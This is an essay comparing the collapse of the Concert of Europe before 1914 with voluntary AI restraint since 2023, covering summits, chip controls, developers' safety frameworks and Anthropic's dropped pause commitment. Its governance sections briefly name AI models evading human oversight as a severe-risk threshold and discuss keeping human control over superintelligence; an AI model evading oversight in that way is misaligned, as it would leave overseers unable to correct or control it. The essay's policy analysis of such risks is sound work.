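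Fear of the future can cause a war even when both sides would gain from a compromise. The political scientist James Fearon set out the reasoning in 1995. In an invented example, Germany and Russia are disputing something worth 100 a year. If they fight now, Germany can expect 50 a year after paying for the war. In three years, when Russia is stronger, Germany could expect only 30 from fighting, so Russia could then force it to accept 30.

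| Germany's choice | Value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Fight now | 10 × 50 = 500 |
| Accept 80 a year for three years, then 30 a year | 240 + 210 = 450 |
| Accept 55 every year | 10 × 55 = 550 |

The last arrangement could leave both countries better off, because war would hurt Russia too. But Russia would have to keep compensating Germany even after it had become strong enough to stop. No court or government could have enforced that promise, so Germany would fight.

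German leaders left plenty of evidence that they thought in this way. The explanation also accounts for the war's timing better than either Fischer's or Waltz's. It fits Russia less well. A country that expected to be much stronger by 1917 had strong reason to avoid a war in 1914, even if doing so hurt its pride, but Russia was the first great power to order general mobilisation. Preventive thinking was also not confined to Berlin. In an essay that H-Diplo/ISSF discussed in 2017, Marc Trachtenberg points to parallels in the thinking of Russian and French leaders, and argues that these would undermine the claim that Germany was mainly responsible.

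Schroeder's explanation and the one based on Russia's growing power overlap more than their supporters usually admit. The Concert had guaranteed each great power's existence and status, which is the kind of promise about the future that Fearon's reasoning requires. No court enforced the guarantee, but it was believable because all the powers had a stake in it and expected to need it themselves. If Schroeder is right that this expectation had gone by 1914, Russia's growth was much more frightening than it would have been in 1840. His account then explains why nobody could reassure Germany, and Russia's growth explains why Germany needed reassurance at that moment.

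### What evidence would decide between them?

Most of the famous documents of July 1914 fit all four explanations, because each allows for frightened governments taking risks. Other kinds of evidence are better for deciding between the explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it over the others | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| German drive for power | German leaders rejecting terms that would have secured both Germany and Austria-Hungary | Nobody offered such terms in time |
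| Anarchy | Powers breaking common rules whenever they were strong enough to do so safely | Russia spared the Ottoman Empire in 1829 |
| Russia's growth | Leaders who feared Russia most pressing hardest for war, and losing interest if its growth stalled | Russia itself did not wait |
| Systemic breakdown | Similar dangers ending differently because governments had stopped making or trusting joint arrangements | The London conference still worked in 1912–13 |

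The most useful comparison is probably between Germany and the other powers. If Germany alone had been willing to risk a general war for the sake of its position, Fischer's explanation would be the simplest. But Mombauer reports that by the eve of the centenary, historians widely accepted that the governments in St Petersburg and Paris had not ruled out war either and hoped for a diplomatic victory. On this view, Russia and France were also willing to take risks, but that does not make the risks equal, since they were responding to a crisis that the Central Powers had started.

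### Is the argument circular?

If the only evidence that the rules had decayed is that war broke out, their decay cannot explain the war. Schroeder needs evidence of decay that people could have seen before July 1914, such as how the powers reacted when a state changed the settlement without their consent.

| Year | Change | Response of the powers |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | Russia rejects the Black Sea clauses | A conference allows it but reaffirms the rule |
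| 1878 | Russia imposes a treaty on the Ottomans | A congress revises the treaty |
| 1885 | Bulgaria takes over Eastern Rumelia, an Ottoman province | Ambassadors confer, and the powers accept a compromise |
| 1897 | Greece sends troops to Crete and fights the Ottomans | The powers occupy Crete, limit Ottoman gains and make the island self-governing |
| 1908 | Austria-Hungary annexes Bosnia | No conference; Germany makes Russia accept |
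| 1911 | Italy invades Libya | No joint response |
| 1913 | The Ottomans retake Adrianople | Protests without action |

These cases are evidence of a real decline, independent of the outbreak of war, but they suggest that it came later than Schroeder thought. He dated the destructive competition from about 1890, yet in 1897 the powers could still mount a fairly ambitious joint operation, although Germany and Austria-Hungary left it the following year. The sharper change came around 1908, so the Bosnian annexation, which Schroeder left off his list, looks more important than most of the colonial quarrels he included.

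A list like this can mislead because whoever draws it up knows that war came in 1914. The early Concert had its violations too. In 1846 Austria annexed Kraków, a free city that the Congress of Vienna had created, and Britain and France only protested. If Europe had gone to war in 1847, historians would no doubt have treated the annexation as very important. A proper test would count every attempt at unilateral change over the century, successful or not, and check whether the powers' response weakened.

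The way the powers treated their allies is a sign of the system's breakdown that is harder to select with hindsight. Bismarck had publicly held Austria-Hungary back in 1888, but in November 1912 Germany promised to support it against Russia. In the same month, according to Otte on the Cambridge Blog, Poincaré extended France's obligations to Russia on his own initiative. Both alliances had become less of a restraint twenty months before the war. Germany withdrew its promise in December because it feared Britain, so fear was now providing some of the restraint that the older rules had provided.

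Schroeder relied heavily on the twenty-five days after the assassination in which nobody called on the Concert. This is weaker as independent evidence, because it belongs to the crisis he was trying to explain. He most needed to connect the Concert's earlier decline to the decision for war, and the evidence for that connection comes from Vienna. Ministers there dismissed a conference in July partly because the last one had served them badly. They gave this reason at the time, so a historian can accept it without knowing how the crisis ended.

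### Otte's criticisms

Thomas Otte has objected that Schroeder saw Europe from Austria-Hungary's point of view. Schroeder judged the other powers mainly by how their policies affected Austria-Hungary, which made British concerns in Persia or Russian fears about the Straits look like distractions. The objection is partly fair, because he was quicker to see how the world looked to Austro-Hungarian ministers than how it looked to Serbs. The best reply is that it makes sense to look for a system's failures in its weakest essential member. Schroeder also did not simply admire Austrian statesmen. His 1962 book on Metternich was rather critical of him, and he put Austria-Hungary ahead of Germany among the powers that started the July Crisis.

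Otte also accuses Schroeder of presenting moral judgements as analysis, and words such as "reckless" and "irresponsible" do sound like moral judgements. Schroeder expected the objection, and admitted that some readers would think he had merely replaced "aggressive" and "defensive" with equally value-laden terms. He answered that one can ask whether a practice would wreck the system without asking whether it was wicked, much as an engineer can call a load unsafe. This works as long as everybody agrees on what the system is for. But the Concert kept the great powers at peace partly by deciding the future of Poles, Greeks and Italians without them, and a Serbian nationalist could understand how such a system worked and still want to bring it down.

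The objection that Schroeder treated states as single persons is harder to answer. His analogies all present each power as one person, whether a card player, a passenger grabbing the wheel or a train driver. The governments of 1914 were much more divided than that. According to Otte, Wilhelm II urged caution on the Austro-Hungarian ambassador before lunch on 5 July and promised him loyal support afterwards. In Serbia, part of the state was encouraging terrorism in June while the prime minister, Pašić, was trying to prevent it. Pašić had read a report about weapons going into Bosnia and ordered a stop to it. He asked the head of military intelligence for an explanation and found the answer unsatisfactory, but the assassination took place before he could complete his inquiry.

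Schroeder could reply that other countries have to deal with a state as a whole, which is why the rules made governments answerable for their officers. Parker reports that he also judged a system partly by whether it could function under mediocre leaders, and that he described Bismarck's successors as ordinary men rather than bellicose ones. If peace in 1914 depended on Franz Ferdinand's opinions or on the emperor's mood at lunch, the system was already giving very little protection. This reply explains well why Europe was in danger, but not why the danger became a war that summer. To explain that, one needs to know who took part in the decisions.

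Otte and Schroeder agree on more than the criticisms suggest. On the Cambridge Blog, Otte describes the international system as a set of norms and agreed ways of settling disputes, which is close to Schroeder's own definition. He also says that Germany's alliance with Austria-Hungary no longer acted as a restraint after the blank cheque. But he regards crises as normal moments of adjustment, like those of a market economy, and thinks the powers had a robust enough framework for handling them. He and Schroeder disagree mainly about how much of that framework was left by 1914.

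### Anderson and the recent reviews

Perry Anderson gave Schroeder one of the two longest chapters in *Disputing Disaster* (2024), a study of six historians of the war's origins. Strachan explains in a History Today review that Anderson himself gives more weight to the long-term failure of the system than to the decisions of July 1914, and links that failure to the collapse of the Concert and a new imperialism after 1885. Strachan thinks Schroeder makes this argument better than the other five. Anderson does, however, doubt Schroeder's view that the smaller states also put peace first in 1815.

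As Strachan summarises it, Anderson's version also exempts Germany from the new imperialism and its wars overseas. That goes too far, because Germany acquired most of its African colonies in 1884–85 and waged a war of extermination against the Herero and Nama in South West Africa from 1904. Schroeder's claim that Germany got less than its rivals is easier to defend, and his wider argument about the habits of High Imperialism is stronger if Germany had learned them too.

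Reviewers disagree about what Anderson's book explains. Mombauer, in *Scholars in Arms*, reads Anderson as asking why so many interpretations survive when the archives have been open for so long, and finds much of the book fresh. The Arts Fuse's *Book Review* calls it lively but complains that it never explains why historians took so long to discover what others had known from the start. Strachan regrets that Anderson leaves out Samuel Williamson, whose work on Austria-Hungary did most to shift attention away from Germany. The omission matters for judging Schroeder because Williamson concluded, from a detailed study of Austro-Hungarian policy, that the system no longer protected Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. His work supports that part of Schroeder's argument even for readers who doubt Schroeder's large claims about civil association.

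The posthumous collection of Schroeder's essays has brought him new readers, many of them on the left. Mathias Fuelling reviewed it for the socialist magazine *Jacobin* in April 2025 under the headline "The Conservative Historian Every Socialist Should Read", and connected Schroeder's work on 1914 with his opposition to American foreign policy. Parker, a former American official who reviewed the book that November, called it a gem. He values its emphasis on norms as well as military power, and thinks Schroeder differs from other historians mainly in his relatively mild view of Germany before 1914. Strachan considers Schroeder's engagement with political science theory sophisticated and sustained, but thinks it has had little effect on how theorists use the case of 1914.

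## Have governments and AI developers kept their promises of restraint?

Governments and companies have been promising one another restraint over artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. Governments have discussed its dangers at a series of summits, and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have published rules for holding back a model they consider too dangerous. This restraint can decay as the Concert's did only to the extent that it existed. A norm breaks when those who gave something up to follow it stop following it. Several of the promises about AI never required anyone to give anything up, so they never became norms that could break in this way.

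### The summits from Bletchley to Paris

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But they promised only to study the risks together, develop their own policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024, and they accepted that their approaches might differ. They did meet again, and their new safety institutes formed a network, but none of this required any government to stop doing anything.

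Four leading developers made a more demanding promise at Bletchley, to let government experts test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had not given Britain's institute the access they had agreed to. At least two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, kept the promise later that year, when the British and American institutes tested their new models before release.

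At Seoul in May 2024, twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning levels of ability at which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the British government's announcement, gives two examples of such abilities: helping people without a state behind them to make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. The governments wanted to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

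France's AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced no shared thresholds. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* (2025) describes a shift from an exclusive focus on safety towards getting people and businesses to use AI. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) reports that many attendees found the summit more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the closing statement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The statement called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025), which hardly any government would oppose.

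The United States and Britain still refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". The British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. Within a few months both countries had removed "safety" from their institutes' names. Chesterman treats the renaming as part of a general "whiplash", but it is weak evidence by itself because the British institute kept testing models.

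The shared thresholds are the clearest case of a norm that was never established. Governments missed their own deadline and never set the limits, so they could not have broken them.

Fear of rivals is one likely reason. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) collects examples of officials and companies using the race with China as an argument against regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the American government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri thinks the argument fails even if the goal is to stay ahead, because a lead in AI does not last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He shows that the argument was common and convenient, but it is harder to show that it decided what happened in Paris, where the French hosts had their own reasons to promote the industry.

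### Chip controls

The United States has used much stronger measures to restrain China. Training and running frontier models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs, so Washington can slow Chinese developers by limiting what Nvidia sells. Its policy has changed direction several times:

- **October 2022.** The Biden administration required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and expected to refuse most of them.
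- **October 2023.** It extended the rule to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limits.
- **January 2025.** In its last days it issued a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.
- **April to December 2025.** The Trump administration blocked sales to China of a weaker chip, the H20, and then allowed them again. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.
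- **November 2026.** A new rule took effect on the 19th. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import.

Unlike the summit declarations, these controls have the force of law. But they restrain a competitor, and the United States never offered to accept a similar limit, nor had China agreed to any. The controls are therefore very little evidence of whether anyone keeps promises. Still, a government willing to trade a security rule for revenue may find it harder to persuade others that the rule is only about safety.

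In 2026 the US government used the same export-control powers on its own companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. It also reports that the administration was restricting some frontier models and releasing others, with few rules and little transparency. The controls took frontier models out of use, which no summit declaration had done, but they gave other governments and companies no common rule to follow.

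### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Interest in common rules revived in 2026. At the G7 summit in Evian in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together. WOKV (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called there for an international forum and said tech companies should not be left to handle safety alone. On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, most by video, and some signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

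The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of results that are safe to publish, and systems for warning one another about serious incidents. Developers also promise to build ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. This promise is specific enough that an outsider could in principle check it.

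Other parts are much looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company that allows little outside testing could say it already complies. The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reports. They call for urgent results on verification but do not say who would verify what. The text contains no deadlines or penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, adds that the text sets no shared risk limits, two and a half years after governments promised at Seoul to develop them. Stanciuc also reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement.

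| Document | Governments that signed | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | No |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 6, then 9 | No | No | Yes, on the later list |

The two figures for the Paris Call come from different copies of the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies, and says the declaration is still open to endorsements. The Dutch copy, dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. Google and Meta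 did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but his government did not sign.

Britain is now trying for something wider. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

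- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Britain has chosen the G20, which includes the two most important governments missing from the Paris Call, the United States and China, but agreement will be harder to reach there. So far the compact is only an aim, so nobody can yet keep or break it.

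### What developers promised at Seoul

The companies' main promise is more specific than anything governments have signed. Sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to voluntary commitments at Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, lists the original signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Others had joined by February 2025.

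Before the Paris summit, each company was to publish a safety framework stating what level of severe risk it would find intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not do so, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". No one could punish a company for crossing the threshold it had set. The companies also allowed themselves to change their approach later, provided they explained why in public.

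Companies have met the duty to publish reasonably well. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count twelve companies with frameworks of this kind, including Anthropic, which published the first in September 2023. At least four of the original sixteen companies at Seoul therefore still had none a year after the deadline. Williams and Freund also say that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In those places a company that drops its framework may now have to answer to a regulator.

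The promise not to build or release a model matters most, and companies had begun to qualify it before anyone tested it. The first version of Anthropic's framework allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would also press the American government to act.

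Other companies took a similar position. OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

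The argument for such clauses is sensible. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company that holds back alone gives up sales and influence and may not make anyone safer. But each company judges its rivals for itself. If one developer relaxes its rules because it wrongly believes a second has done so, the second can then cite the first as a reason to relax its own, and a third can cite both. The clauses restrain companies only if they can see accurately what the others are doing.

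### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels", which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the safety measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

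Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund describe a second reason, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice when a model crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very expensive measures or a pause.

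The company still binds itself in some situations, which it lists in an appendix:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
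| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The bar for "highly capable" is very high. The model must be able to fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of a large, top-tier research team in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. The table also leaves out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic promises no delay in that case. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it might lower if rivals did not follow. They note that it now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

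Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, which include filters against requests for help with chemical or biological weapons and security against the theft of its models. It added a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. By July 2026 it had revised the policy four more times.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of its policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always said it might revise key commitments if others did not make similar ones, though he accepts that readers could easily get the impression it had bound itself unconditionally. A LessWrong commenter on the same post quoted an early description of such policies, which said that developers would delay a model if necessary to get safeguards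 in place. The commenter thought it would be odd to read into this an unstated exception for when rivals did not delay. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), summarizes the change as Anthropic no longer promising to hold back unsafe models "if someone else did it first".

Williams and Freund are probably closest to the truth. They say that Anthropic gave the impression it had made a binding promise and did not correct people who believed it had. They already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise it would not keep. But they worry that other developers, many of whom copied Anthropic's framework, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding new reports.

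Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. It explained the change publicly, as the Seoul commitments required, but gave up much of the substance of its promise there not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not control. Pausing had never become a practice among developers, but others lost confidence that one leading company would stop on its own. Anthropic did keep its safeguards against weapons misuse, on which it had spent a lot of effort.

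If the problem is that no company can risk stopping alone, developers should want rules that stop them together. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an open letter in July 2026. According to Fortune, they wanted tools that could check whether companies had slowed down and that would apply to all of them equally and simultaneously. The letter did not commit any of their employers to slow down.

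### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, soon after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain practical gain in finding them.

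Anthropic had made no specific promise to do this. Williams and Freund note that the February policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, and under older versions Anthropic had only been assessing them. So the company's most visible act of restraint that year concerned a danger for which it had set no threshold. This is decent evidence that a developer may hold back without a formal commitment, and that dropping a commitment does not mean abandoning all caution.

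The restriction was also short, and gave defenders about two months to repair their software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes the safeguards, including one that passed some requests to a weaker model. Other developers had not agreed to wait, and Anthropic kept building stronger models during the restriction.

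### Outside evaluators and a proposal for limits

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on what developers chose to tell them. Anthropic's February policy required independent review of a risk report only if the model was highly capable and the company had cut a significant part of the text. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do broader reviews, and Williams and Freund replied that the company could do more to help create them.

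Anthropic went well beyond that policy in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), which announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

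These agreements give outsiders a much better chance of noticing a broken promise, but they are still voluntary. A bank cannot refuse an examiner, who works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators in and negotiated the terms. The agreements are also only a few weeks old, so nobody knows what either company will do when an evaluator wants to publish something seriously damaging.

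On 30 November OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) describes the plan by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Developers would agree on the limit and raise it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate for the next step. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than surrender human control. Their proposal addresses the problem Anthropic gave as its reason in February, since all developers would stop at the same point. But no other company has to accept it, and OpenAI did not promise to observe such a limit alone.

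Parties that agree on a limit must also agree on how to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity for that word is 4. If the probability is one in two, the perplexity is 2. Lower scores mean better prediction and usually a more capable model.

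Anthropic answered on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's figures on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers also improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. This can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan thought that a limit on perplexity would therefore push developers to do more reinforcement learning, and that their models could become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

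## Does AI governance resemble Europe before 1914?

AI developers' restraint since 2023 has been mostly voluntary and informal, as the Concert of Europe was. Karpf compares the two directly in *The Mythos Deferral*, an essay published in 2026, soon after Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview. It opens with a fictional letter in which six regulators thank the company for waiting. Karpf composed the letter from public statements that central banks, cyber-security agencies and a department of the European Commission issued within about ten days.

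Karpf reads these thanks as an admission of weakness. The regulators could not test such a model themselves, had no law that let them delay it, and had no authority over developers in China or the Gulf. Karpf thinks informal cooperation works while the members agree, then weakens, and finally collapses when one refuses to take part. In the essay's history of the Concert, Bismarck's Germany was the first power to refuse. In AI, the first to refuse might be a Chinese developer, a state programme in the Gulf, or OpenAI.

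### Two accounts of how the Concert failed

By contrast, in Schroeder's account Prussia, which Bismarck turned into Germany, had belonged to the Concert from the beginning, and after 1871 Bismarck worked to prevent another war. Schroeder argued that the rules lapsed because established members, from Britain and France in the Crimean War to Austria-Hungary in July 1914, stopped making sacrifices for them. Karpf also says the Concert worked without a binding treaty, but the Final Act of 1815 was one.

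The two histories lead to different advice. Karpf wants governments to use the time that voluntary restraint gives them to build something stronger, such as a mature European AI Act and an American institute that can properly test models. Schroeder's history suggests that treaties are not enough among great powers, since they jointly guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839 and Germany still invaded in 1914. It also suggests watching what the system's respectable members still give up, whether they hold back their friends, and whether the weakest of them has a reason to stay. For AI, that would mean worrying about the leading developers' clauses on matching their rivals at least as much as about a future developer that ignores everyone.

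Events since the essay fit Schroeder's version slightly better. No outsider ended the restriction on Mythos. Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, with safeguards, two months later. OpenAI, which Karpf names as a possible spoiler, gave "critical cyber defenders" first access to GPT-5.5, a model that may have matched Mythos, according to the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. But Anthropic had always planned a staged release, and a few months' experience cannot show which way such an arrangement will eventually fail.

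An older proposal to revive the Concert illustrates the same difference. Project Syndicate's *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, published after tense American–Chinese talks in Alaska in 2021, proposes a standing group of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. The group would consult rather than make decisions, and would help develop norms for cyberspace, though the article doesn't mention AI. Members could still act alone when they thought their vital interests were at stake. Schroeder would probably have seen this exception as the central problem, since every government that went to war in 1914 believed its vital interests required war.

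Nobody appears to have explicitly applied Schroeder's explanation to AI. Several writers describe parts of a similar mechanism without mentioning him, and the rest of the comparison is inference.

### Shared rules

The Concert's main rules concerned borders, so violations such as the Dutch army's entry into Belgium in 1831 were easy to see without an inspection. Karpf makes a related point about modern agreements. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer regulated measured quantities of chemicals, and nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but no comparable measurement can show that a model is safe enough for Europe's banks. OpenAI has since proposed one measure of capability, which Anthropic thinks developers could easily game.

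The difficulty is greater between governments. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's economic and military secrets. The volume is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

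Writers disagree about whether common rules are now forming. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that the major powers are beginning to agree about the worst dangers. A month later, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) described the two countries as moving apart, though the United Nations' own forum on AI was making progress. Both could be right, since governments can fear the same disaster and still disagree about who should prevent it. But sharing a fear does not mean they have agreed on a rule, and in July 1914 Grey's horror of a general war did not bring Austria-Hungary to a conference.

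On this part of the mechanism, AI governance differs from Europe before 1914 mainly because it has fewer rules to lose. That conclusion is an inference, but Karpf and the arms-control specialists give good reasons to think new rules will be hard to enforce.

### Restraining one's own side

Schroeder thought that a power in a crisis must restrain its allies as well as its opponents. The nearest equivalent in AI is how a government treats its own companies. Ferguson describes an American government that had decided not to regulate them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI. In May President Donald Trump postponed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new models, saying that he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models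 for review thirty days before release.

American export controls took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks in 2026. ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* says the government blocked the export of Mythos for a time, then relented because it feared losing a narrow lead to China. If that account of its motives is correct, the government was in a position similar to France's before 1914. French ministers could see the danger in Russia's Balkan policy but were more afraid of weakening their own side.

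The resemblance is an inference, and it fails on one important point, because the US government has far more control over Anthropic or OpenAI than France ever had over Russia. France could not give Russia orders and had reason to fear that Russia would find another partner, whereas an American company cannot easily move its data centres, staff and customers to a rival power. When the US government declines to use that control, it therefore has a weaker excuse than France had.

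A closer parallel to Schroeder's alliances comes from research on small wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) considers great powers that support opposite sides in a local conflict. During the Cold War, patrons often had hours to decide and enough distance from their clients to deny involvement or hold them back. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions could reduce both advantages. The actions of a client's machines might then commit its patron before the patron's ministers had met. This is a forecast, but the mechanism is specific and would make the duty to restrain allies much harder to carry out.

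### Who thinks time is running out?

Germany and Austria-Hungary took a great risk in 1914 partly because their leaders expected to be weaker later. Ferguson thinks Chinese leaders may be reasoning similarly, though he compares their position with the Soviet Union's between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. An American AI model that can break into most computer systems gives China reason to fear an attack before it catches up. In May 2026 Anthropic publicly recommended that the United States "lock in" a lead of one to two years. Ferguson concludes that China may believe it is in more danger the longer it waits.

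He expects a limited move. China might claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist. Most of the world's best AI chips come from Taiwan, so control of the island would remove China's greatest disadvantage. In early July 1914, German leaders similarly expected a quick local success that the other powers would accept.

China, however, does not much resemble Austria-Hungary. ISS African Futures estimates that China lags America in AI by about seven months and expects its economy to be 22 per cent larger than America's by 2050 on present trends. China is more like Germany before 1914, whose economy was gaining on its rivals' while its generals worried about the next few years. Historians have argued that Germany's leaders should have trusted their economy and waited. Chinese leaders have at least as much reason to wait, unless they believe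 that a short lead in AI could become permanent.

Whether anyone would start a war over such a lead is uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that states have attacked before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But they also give reasons for doubt: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not destroy a rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also see little sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, and attribute most of the talk of a race to people and companies in the United States.

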